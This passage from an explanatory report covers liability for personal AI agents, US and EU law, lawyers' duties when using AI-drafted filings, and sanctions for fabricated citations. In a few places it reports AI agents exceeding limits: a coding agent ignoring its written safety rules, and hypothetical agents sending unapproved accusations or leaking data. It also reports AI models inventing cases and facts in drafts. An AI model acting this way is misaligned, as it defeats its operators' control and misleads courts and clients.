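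Banks are also moving the risk to users. Barmann (2026) reports in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that banks are rewriting their terms of service to ban personal AI agents. Federal law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transactions, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the limit may not apply when an AI agent moves the money, because the consumer has handed over her card or credentials. The association has an interest in this reading, since its members would otherwise bear the loss, but a court could plausibly decide that someone who shares a password has authorised what follows.

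An outsider who tricks the AI agent into sending an unapproved message is liable in principle. But such people are hard to find, so the loss will usually fall on the user or on a company that failed to take reasonable precautions.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since the start of 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers freelance consultants as well as software companies. In California, the statute would now defeat Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own words.

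Lee and colleagues stress that the law is narrow. It does not create strict liability, so the company would still have to prove its whole case against the consultant. Defendants keep their other defences and may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much others were to blame.

The consultant therefore could not escape responsibility by saying that her AI agent made the accusation on its own. She could argue that she had no reason to expect it, because the software had handled her email for a year without inventing anything. She could also blame the developer, for instance if an update had switched off the confirmation step. The foreseeability argument is close to the barred defense, and a clever lawyer will often be able to turn one into the other. But arguing foreseeability requires evidence of what people knew and did, and a defendant who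 kept no records will have little. The statute probably also stops defendants from arguing that the AI agent is an independent third party whose intervention breaks the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wants to reach a similar result without a new law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson saw such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried first.

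Some AI companies had blamed incidents on systems that escaped their operators, but Ferguson also claimed that the logs showed those systems were following instructions. The PocketOS incident does not fit that claim, since the AI agent broke its written rules. It does fit a weaker claim, that the software never went beyond the access people had given it. The weaker claim is nearly as useful to a victim, because somebody chose to grant that access.

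Ferguson has argued that a developer should not be liable merely because customers could use a general tool to deceive people. He made this argument in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its users would break the law. On the same reasoning, a developer would not be answerable to the FTC simply because its AI agent could send a defamatory email. A developer would be at greater risk if it falsely advertised that its agent always asks before sending. Ferguson supported the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which had deceived consumers about what its AI could do.

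BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that, five days after the Austin event, a senior official confirmed an industry-wide FTC investigation into the dangers AI products pose to consumers. The investigation may produce evidence that private claimants can use. But Ferguson's remarks do not bind courts, and a private company cannot sue under the section of the FTC Act that he enforces. The company that lost the $50,000 order would have to rely on ordinary state law.

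### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union has made developers easier to sue, but only for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An AI agent released earlier can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

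The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot use its terms to exclude or limit this liability, so a $240 cap would have no effect on such a claim.

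None of this would help with the consultant's email. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Damage to reputation is also not among the kinds of damage it covers. The company's cancelled order therefore falls outside the directive, and so would the consultant's own loss if she had to compensate the company.

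A message could still lead to a claim if it caused one of the listed harms. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a person who develops a diagnosed illness after an AI agent sends a cruel falsehood to her family might have a case. Someone whose AI agent deletes her family photographs would have a clearer case. For lost money and reputation, Europeans must rely on national contract and liability law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

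### Attribute the act to people, or make the AI agent pay?

The problem that Ayres and Balkin saw with legal tests based on a state of mind affects hacking law as well as the senator's defamation claim. The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are badly equipped to extend liability to AI agents. The main federal statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. If an AI agent does something harmful that no person intended, nobody may be liable under such laws.

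Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, offer a way round this in a 2026 white paper, which Lee and colleagues summarise. They call AI systems *phantom agents* because the systems act in the world but the law does not recognise them as responsible for anything. They propose separating the question of legal personhood from how the law assigns intent. A corporation has no mind, but courts already find that corporations intended things. Courts could also treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, then attribute it to a developer, deployer or user rather than to the AI itself.

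Gervais and Nay would have a court consider five factors. In the case of the consultant's email, the first factor, the gap between the request and the AI agent's action, points strongly towards intent, because she asked for a note about a late report and the agent sent an accusation. The second, whether the software kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, hardly applies. The third, whether the developer designed the product to earn trust, would depend on how it built and marketed the product. The fourth is whether anyone can reconstruct why the accusation appeared. The fifth is the setting, which here is ordinary business correspondence and does not involve vulnerable people.

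A wide gap between instruction and action is a reason to call the conduct intentional, but also a reason not to blame the person who gave the instruction, which makes it hard for a court to choose a defendant. If a court assigned the software's "intent" to the consultant, she could lose the senator's case over a sentence she never saw. Assigning it to the developer seems fairer here, but less so if she had told the AI agent to write as aggressively as possible. The five factors do not settle who should be the defendant, and Lee and colleagues point out that they are not yet part of any legal test. They are probably most useful for deciding what evidence to ask for.

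In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the law must first be able to tell which AI did the harm. That is difficult because software can copy itself, split and merge, and what looks like one AI agent may be several models working together. Tying each action to a human being is useful, but they also want the law to distinguish one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. They propose a more radical solution, an "algorithmic corporation", which is a legal entity owned by humans and run by an AI agent. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, so the AI agent would have something to lose.

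This would answer the objection that software has no assets, but whether it would deter anything depends on how the AI agent behaves when its corporation's money is at stake. If developers train an AI agent to protect its corporation's funds, it might learn to hide its mistakes. Gervais and Nay object to the related idea of legal personhood for AI, which they call "a blunt instrument", because they think existing rules of attribution can serve the same purpose.

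The more immediate problem is that a separate entity can shield the people behind it from liability. Ordinary corporations already limit their owners' losses to what they invested. If the consultant's AI agent belonged to an algorithmic corporation with $500 in its account, the company might recover only $500 for its lost $50,000 order. Lawmakers could require such entities to carry insurance or keep a minimum amount of capital, as they do with banks and insurers. The consultant would then pay for her AI agent's mistakes through insurance premiums, and the company would no longer have to prove that she had been careless.

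## What must a lawyer do before AI-drafted work reaches a court?

In the United States, lawyers may let AI draft a court filing, but they must check the draft, correct it and sign it themselves. After that, they answer for it as if they had written every word. Courts and professional bodies broadly agree on this, but not on how thorough the check must be.

Suppose the company sues the consultant in a federal court in California for disclosing a trade secret, after her AI agent leaked the company's price list. Her lawyer wants the judge to dismiss the case because the complaint does not describe any steps the company took to keep its prices secret. He has an AI agent that can search case law, write the motion and file it electronically with the court.

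### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in the lawyer's own name. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. Under the rule, as quoted in Richmond's *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

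A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, to the best of his knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that he has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that existing law supports his legal arguments or he has a serious argument for changing it. He also certifies that his factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that he has a reasonable basis for denying any of the other side's factual claims. Many states have copied this wording, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* is almost identical.

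The certificate is about the lawyer's inquiry, so it makes no difference whether he, a junior colleague or an AI model wrote the text. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and nondelegable. A 1993 amendment made law firms jointly responsible in most cases, but it did not release the signer. A lawyer who lets a colleague sign the paper also certifies it if he later argues from it in court.

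A lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before filing, however honestly he believes the draft is accurate. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this objective standard even to a client who had signed court papers. The client, a directory publisher, claimed that a competitor had copied errors the publisher had planted in its own listings. The trial court spent about an hour making phone calls and found that most of these "errors" were correct. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes, so a lawyer who cites an invented case will rarely be able to show that his inquiry was reasonable, even if he sincerely believed the case was real.

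Rule 11 does not cover requests for evidence and the responses to them, which have their own signature rule. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, but a judge who raises the problem on their own initiative need not wait.

### The professional duties behind it

The lawyer also answers to the authorities that license him. Most states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Suppose the AI agent drafts a motion with thirty citations, and one of the cited cases does not exist.

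A lawyer who files an AI draft without checking it, and so cites a fake case, has probably breached Rule 1.1, even without knowing that the case was fake. The rule requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. It also covers the choice of software. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) warns that a lawyer who picks a tool without evaluating its accuracy may already have failed this duty.

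Rule 3.1 bars claims and arguments that have no serious basis in law and fact. Suppose the draft also argues that prices can never be trade secrets and cites a real case that did not hold this. A search for the case's name would confirm only that the case exists, and the lawyer would have to read the decision to discover the problem.

Candour to the court, under Rule 3.3, depends more on what the lawyer knows. He must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law, and he must correct any material false statement he has already made. A lawyer who unknowingly cited a case the AI invented has probably not breached the first duty, but he has to act once his opponent tells him the case is invented. He must also disclose any decision he knows of that binds the court and directly contradicts his client's position, if the other side has not cited it. An AI draft may omit such a decision, and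 checking the draft's citations would not reveal the omission, so a competent lawyer has to do some research of his own.

Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers (5.1) and nonlawyers (5.3) act in line with the profession's rules. If an associate operated the AI agent, the firm should have trained her to use it and decided who would check its work. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a junior lawyer also must not use AI improperly just because a supervisor told her to.

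Rule 8.4 prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation. Missing a fake citation is normally only careless, but telling the judge "I read all of these cases" after reading none of them is dishonest. California's version also covers reckless misrepresentation, so a lawyer there could break the rule by vouching for a draft without caring whether it was true.

### How much checking is enough?

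The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the national starting point. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check AI work depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who tests a tool by hand on some of a large set of contracts and finds its summaries accurate does not necessarily have to read the rest. The opinion is stricter about courts. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority.

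State bodies have mostly followed. The Alaska Bar Association lists Texas, North Carolina, Kentucky, Florida and the District of Columbia among the places that reached similar conclusions. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on diligence and verification.

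One objection to a sliding scale is that lawyers have to guess where they fall on it, and learn they were wrong only when a judge or disciplinary body disagrees. Published criticism has mostly targeted inconsistency between jurisdictions. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* describes court rules and ethics opinions as a patchwork that lacks the uniformity and enforceability of a statute. In August 2026 a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

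The ABA's flexibility about verification makes sense for work that stays inside the firm. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments and discards nine gains nothing by verifying those nine. The flexibility is harder to defend for filings, where a fixed minimum would be easy to state. The lawyer would have to confirm that each cited case exists, is still good law, and supports the point.

### California's guidance on AI agents

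In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider new guidance on AI agents. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reports that the working group watched live demonstrations of such agents before revising its 2023 advice.

The resulting guidance requires more oversight for systems with more autonomy. Autonomy makes it easier for a lawyer to rely on work that nobody has reviewed. Errors can also build on each other. An AI agent that invents a case during research may organise the whole motion around it.

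The State Bar of California requires a lawyer to review and approve every document before it goes to a court. It also bars lawyers from letting AI systems autonomously file documents, communicate with the court or make representations on their behalf. A lawyer may therefore have an AI agent write a draft for him to review, but he may not approve the draft unread or give the agent a standing instruction to file. The ban covers even minor messages, such as an agent emailing the judge's clerk on its own to ask for a later hearing date.

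The guidance divides competence into two duties. Before using a system, lawyers must understand what it can do without prompting, what data it can access and how it tends to fail. After using it, they must apply their own professional judgement to its output. They must also reassess the system periodically, because an update can change how it behaves.

This guidance interprets existing duties and is not itself a rule. In March 2026 the State Bar's ethics committee proposed adding similar language to the official comments on six rules. The proposed comment on competence would require a lawyer to independently review and verify "any output" used in representing a client, as quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). That would leave much less room for the ABA's sliding scale. Another proposed comment would require lawyers to make sure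 that no authority they cite is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

California's Supreme Court, which decides whether to adopt these proposals, does not appear to have done so. The committee revised them on 12 June, and Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported that another round of public comment would follow in August. On 3 September, the California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) still described new rules as "on the horizon", and there is no public sign that the court has acted since.

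### California's new statute

The legislature moved faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), prohibits a court paper from containing any citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting the paper has not "personally verified". Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026) quotes lawyers at Holland & Knight, who point out that this covers citations from associates, paralegals and old briefs as well as from AI.

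An earlier version of the bill required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) records a later plan to let a supervised lawyer do the reading. The final text drops the word "read", but this may not save much work, since confirming that a case supports an argument requires reading at least the relevant part.

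The citation rule amends California's counterpart to Rule 11, so federal judges will continue to apply Rule 11 itself. But SB 574 also places duties directly on California lawyers, who must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors, and may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI.

Fraser (2026) objects in *California SB 574* that this ban makes no exception for supervised work. California courts have struggled for a century to define the practice of law, and they have sometimes included software that gives customised help with court forms. Read literally, the ban would let a lawyer ask a paralegal, but not an AI model, for a first draft. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section, which sets conditions for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law". Holland & Knight more plausibly reads the ban as allowing AI to research and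 draft while the lawyer keeps the legal judgement. The ban would then add little to existing ethics rules, and Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology has called the bill largely "duplicative" of them.

### Is software like an assistant?

In Formal Opinion 2026-01, from May 2026, the Alabama State Bar regards AI as a nonlawyer assistant, which brings it under Rule 5.3. The bar advises lawyers to treat an AI draft like a first-year associate's first draft. Such a draft needs substantive review as well as proofreading.

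Alabama's advice on AI agents is similar to California's but more procedural. Alabama advises firms to have a documented human checkpoint before an AI agent takes any action on a client's matter, define in writing what the agent may do autonomously, and audit the agent's activity logs. The first two recommendations conflict, because an agent that must wait for approval before every action does nothing autonomously. Alabama probably means that the agent may search and draft freely but must stop for approval before it contacts anyone. California's ban on autonomous filing is clearer on this point.

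A partner who signs a brief without reading it cannot blame the software that wrote it, any more than he could blame a paralegal. The usual measures for supervising an assistant also apply to AI, such as clear instructions, limits on access and closer review of difficult work.

The comparison with a new associate works less well as a guide to what the reviewer should look for. A new associate may misread a case, but she will rarely invent one, and her uncertainty often shows in her writing. An AI model can fabricate a case and write about it as confidently as a real one. If the partner asks the associate where she found a quotation, she can show him the page, and she risks her career if she lies. An AI model may answer the same question with another fabrication. A partner also learns over the years which associates he can trust, but a developer can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight.

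Software is easier to supervise in some respects. It can record every search it runs, and a firm can configure it so that it cannot file anything.

The legal basis for supervision can also matter. In a footnote, California's guidance bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on competence and keeps Rule 5.3 for people. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer who properly supervised an assistant may not be responsible for a lie the assistant hid from him. If the AI agent is only a tool, the only issue is whether the lawyer's own work was good enough, because nobody else's misconduct is involved. California's approach fits the facts better, since software has no professional obligations to breach.

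### One motion, from prompt to signature

The consultant's lawyer removes the AI agent's access to the court's filing system before he asks for a draft. Only instructing the agent not to file would be weaker protection, as PocketOS found when a coding agent ignored its written safety rules. The lawyer also decides which of his client's documents the agent may see, a decision that raises separate duties of confidentiality.

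The lawyer chooses the main argument himself, because strategy is part of the judgement he may not hand over. In his prompt, he names the court, attaches the complaint and asks for a source for every statement. Ten minutes later he has a twelve-page motion with thirty citations. It includes an unrequested argument that the consultant is not responsible because the software leaked the price list autonomously. He deletes it because California's AB 316 bars that defence in civil cases under state law, and he doubts that a federal judge would be more receptive to it.

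He then looks up each citation in a legal database. At five minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. The invented case is easy to catch, but the misused one takes longer because he has to read it. He spends another hour searching for decisions that the draft left out and finds one from the Ninth Circuit that goes against his client. He now has to explain in the motion why her case is different.

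Checking the facts takes half an hour. The draft states that the company had emailed its price list to all its suppliers. That would help the consultant a great deal, but neither the complaint nor her files mention it, so he takes the sentence out.

The Alabama State Bar recommends that a second lawyer or a senior paralegal also read the motion. That is sensible, but it does not replace the lawyer's own check. He then notes which tool he used, what he asked it to do, what it produced and how he verified the result. If a mistake surfaces later, these notes will be his best evidence of a reasonable inquiry. Finally, he signs the motion and uploads it himself.

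A week later, the company's lawyer points out a misquotation that the filing lawyer missed. The filing lawyer must correct it if it matters to the case, and he cannot rely on it at the hearing, because that would certify the error again.

### When there is too much to read

Four hours of checking is manageable for one motion. But the AI agent could draft ten such motions in a morning, and checking them all would take a full working week. The rules require the same checking for every motion, however many there are, so the firm would have to file less or hire more people to check.

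A lawyer needs to check every citation, not just a sample, even if the software is very accurate. If 99% of its citations were correct and errors occurred independently, a motion with thirty citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one. At 99.9%, the chance falls to 3%, but a firm that filed 200 such motions a year would still submit about six bad citations. A judge has no reason to accept an invented precedent, although a client who wants a fast review of 10,000 contracts may accept a small error rate. Better software may also make reviewers less careful, since it is hard to stay alert through hundreds of correct citations.

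California's guidance makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Taken literally, this is impossible with an AI agent that runs hundreds of searches and writes notes to itself. A workable reading would cover whatever leaves the firm and whatever the lawyer relies on. Under that reading, however, the lawyer could miss important choices, because the agent may discard a promising line of cases early on and the finished draft will show no trace of it. Regular audits of the logs would catch some of these choices.

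A second program can confirm that a case exists and compare a quotation with the original much faster than a person can, so it is sensible to use one to find suspicious citations. If such programs become reliably better than a tired associate, a federal judge could decide that using one was an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". SB 574 is harder to satisfy this way, because a lawyer who relies on a program to confirm a citation has hardly verified it personally.

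## What have courts done about filings that AI got wrong?

As far as the records show, most lawyers caught filing AI errors in US courts have paid either nothing or a few thousand dollars. But in 2026 courts also suspended lawyers, removed them from cases and, in at least one lawsuit, entered judgment against the client. The lawyers who fared worst had usually lied about the errors or repeated them.

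### Counting the cases

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline injury claim in which lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge found bad faith and fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The judge also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

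The judge attached one of the fake cases to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research services, both added the fake case's full text to the databases lawyers use to check citations, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has been collecting such decisions in a database since April 2025. It held about 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the American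 entries in October and found that 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI model made up, even if it imposed no sanction, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. Some entries record only a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 that listed a sum of money (the median was $3,000) and 116 marked as professional sanctions. The sums include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

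The database cannot include errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. Even counts of published decisions differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would give a reliable count of sanctions, but not of errors.

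### Which lawyers get caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out who these lawyers are. She downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved lawyers or paralegals. After she removed a duplicate and two misfiled cases, 114 remained, dating from June 2023 onwards. She then read the court orders to identify each lawyer's firm and looked up its size.

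Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The faulty filing came from the claimant's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 of the cases, including ChatGPT in 18 and Westlaw's own AI products in six. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including a family lawyer whom courts faulted in four cases within 30 days.

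This doesn't show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn describes a profession dominated by small and solo practices and had no figures on how many filings each kind of firm makes. But small firms might plausibly make more of these errors. They have fewer people to check a draft, and some cannot afford full access to legal databases, which was one of the excuses in *Mata*. Claimants' lawyers also often work for a share of the winnings, so an extra hour of checking earns them nothing.

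Pfefferkorn's sample is also old. Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 up to October, over three times as many as Pfefferkorn studied. About half of the 117 entries that named a tool still named ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers.

### Four rulings from the appeals courts

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. She had named two legal research products among her sources, but the court did not establish which had produced the errors in her filing. It wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming", as Vaquill quotes the opinion. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) highlights the judges' observation that false quotations from real cases were now common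 and harder to recognise than fake cases.

A month later the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, imposed a much heavier penalty. Glenn Whiting had sued the city of Athens, Tennessee, over an incident at a fireworks show, and his lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed briefs in three related appeals. *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in those briefs, leaving out anything that could have been a typing error. The court had ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the cases, state whether they had used AI and explain how they checked their citations. The lawyers did none of this, replying that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it and that the court was harassing them. The court never found out whether AI had written the briefs, but it could punish the lawyers without knowing.

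Rule 11, the usual basis for such sanctions, applies in trial courts. The Sixth Circuit relied first on Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which lets an appeals court make the losing side pay for a frivolous appeal. An appeal can be frivolous because no argument could have won it or because of the arguments the lawyers chose to make. The court put Whiting's appeal in the second group because his lawyers had cited invented law, though real law might have supported him.

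Rule 38 covers only the other side's costs and fees. To fine the lawyers as well, the court used its inherent authority, the power courts have to protect their own proceedings. This requires bad faith, so the court had to find that the appeals were meritless, that the lawyers knew or should have known it, and that they had an improper motive. The finding on motive is the most debatable. The judges reasoned that the lawyers had tried to force a result the law did not allow, but that could describe almost any brief built on an invented case, even one by a lawyer who honestly trusted his software. Irion and Egli's refusal to explain themselves made the finding easier to defend.

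Each of them had to pay the court $15,000. Together they also owed the city's legal fees for all three appeals and double its other costs.

Three weeks later, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the same court was more lenient with Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing against his sentence for a drug offence. A member of Howe's staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to get a first draft, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. He filed the brief under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspicious. The Sixth Circuit found three quotations that appear nowhere in the sources cited for them, although the sources are real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed an increased sentence in a case where it had upheld one, and a search for the cases' names would not have revealed any of these errors.

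Howe admitted everything, and the court did not fine him. But it held that he should not have left staff to supervise the software's work. It refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association and its own chief judge, who can start disciplinary proceedings.

The fourth ruling is *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), which the Ninth Circuit issued in June. Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, had signed a brief for three asylum seekers that cited two cases that do not exist. He later filed a correction in which he called the citations "typographical errors" and substituted two real cases that had similar names but did not support his arguments. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court then learned that unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's legal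 arguments and that the two lawyers did not normally check the graduates' citations. Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, quotes the judges calling this an "extraordinary confession".

The lawyers said they had not suspected AI because their firm had banned it. The ban did not protect them, because the court found that they committed the breach when they signed and filed the text, however it had been produced. The court fined each of them $2,500, suspended both from practising before it for six months and, as the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports, ordered them to disclose any use of AI in their filings for two years.

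### From one court to the whole profession

In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals took a lawyer's six-month suspension from a federal appeals court and applied it for the same six months to the immigration courts, the Department of Homeland Security and its own proceedings. It did so because a ban from one appeals court may have little effect on an immigration lawyer who can keep working in the immigration courts. Sethi argued that a duty to disclose or verify would be enough and that his clients would suffer. The board found his account of the clients' hardship too vague. Its regulations also presume that it will follow a federal court's suspension unless the lawyer shows a good reason why it should not.

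State supreme courts can go further and suspend the lawyer. Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four non-existent cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge told her to produce them, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law. At a hearing she offered three different cases before she admitted using AI. The judge ordered her to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by the time of her disciplinary hearing.

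Wilson's suspension was for more than the four fake cases, however, so it doesn't show what penalty they would have brought on their own. The complaint against her covered five client matters, and a couple she had represented in a dispute over a roof had already won $625,000 from her for malpractice. The AI errors were part of a longer record of neglect and false statements to courts.

In Canada, a lawyer who relied on AI-fabricated citations had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). An expert told the newspaper that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered a higher amount. Costs mainly reimburse the regulator for bringing the case, so this payment serves a purpose more like that of the legal fees in *Whiting* than that of the $15,000 fines.

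In the United Kingdom, a single invented case can be enough for a court to refer a lawyer to the regulator for possible discipline. The Upper Tribunal did so in November 2025 in *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, where Charlotin lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 18% of his entries to lawyers or their firms, compared with about 39% of the American entries in Charlotin's database. The two collections are hard to compare because Lee includes suspected and disputed errors, and nearly half of his entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer.

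### Several lawyers, one filing

US courts often require a lawyer from another state to work with a local one, who may see a brief only shortly before the deadline. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

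The judge held all three lawyers in breach, then looked at each one's conduct to decide who should pay. Receiving the draft late would be a poor excuse on its own, because a signature certifies the same inquiry however little time the lawyer had. If courts excused it, out-of-state lawyers would have a reason to send their drafts late, and the local signature would mean very little. Accepting the blame probably helped the local lawyer more than the late delivery did.

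Other courts have divided the blame differently. Only Sethi's name was on the briefs in *Lnu*, but Rounds received the same penalty because he had misled the judges in person. In *Whiting*, Irion and Egli were fined separately but were jointly liable for the city's fees, so the city could collect all of the fees from either of them. This is harsh on whichever lawyer has more money, but it spares the city from having to prove who wrote which page, which the lawyers had refused to disclose.

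Firms can protect themselves by taking precautions. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, the judge punished the lawyers responsible but not their firm. Farashahi attributes this mainly to the firm's AI committee and its rules against using AI without verification. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, a lawyer filed several papers with fabricated quotations. After losing her motion, she asked the court to reconsider in a document that contained even more. Her firm, however, paid over $55,000 towards the opposing side's legal fees, and the court withdrew her permission to appear, according to Ward and Smith's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

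Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' filings. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that in at least two cases courts refused these lawyers their fees or other relief. That gives lawyers a reason to read their opponents' briefs closely, but it makes their clients pay for checking the other side's work.

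### What happens to the client's case

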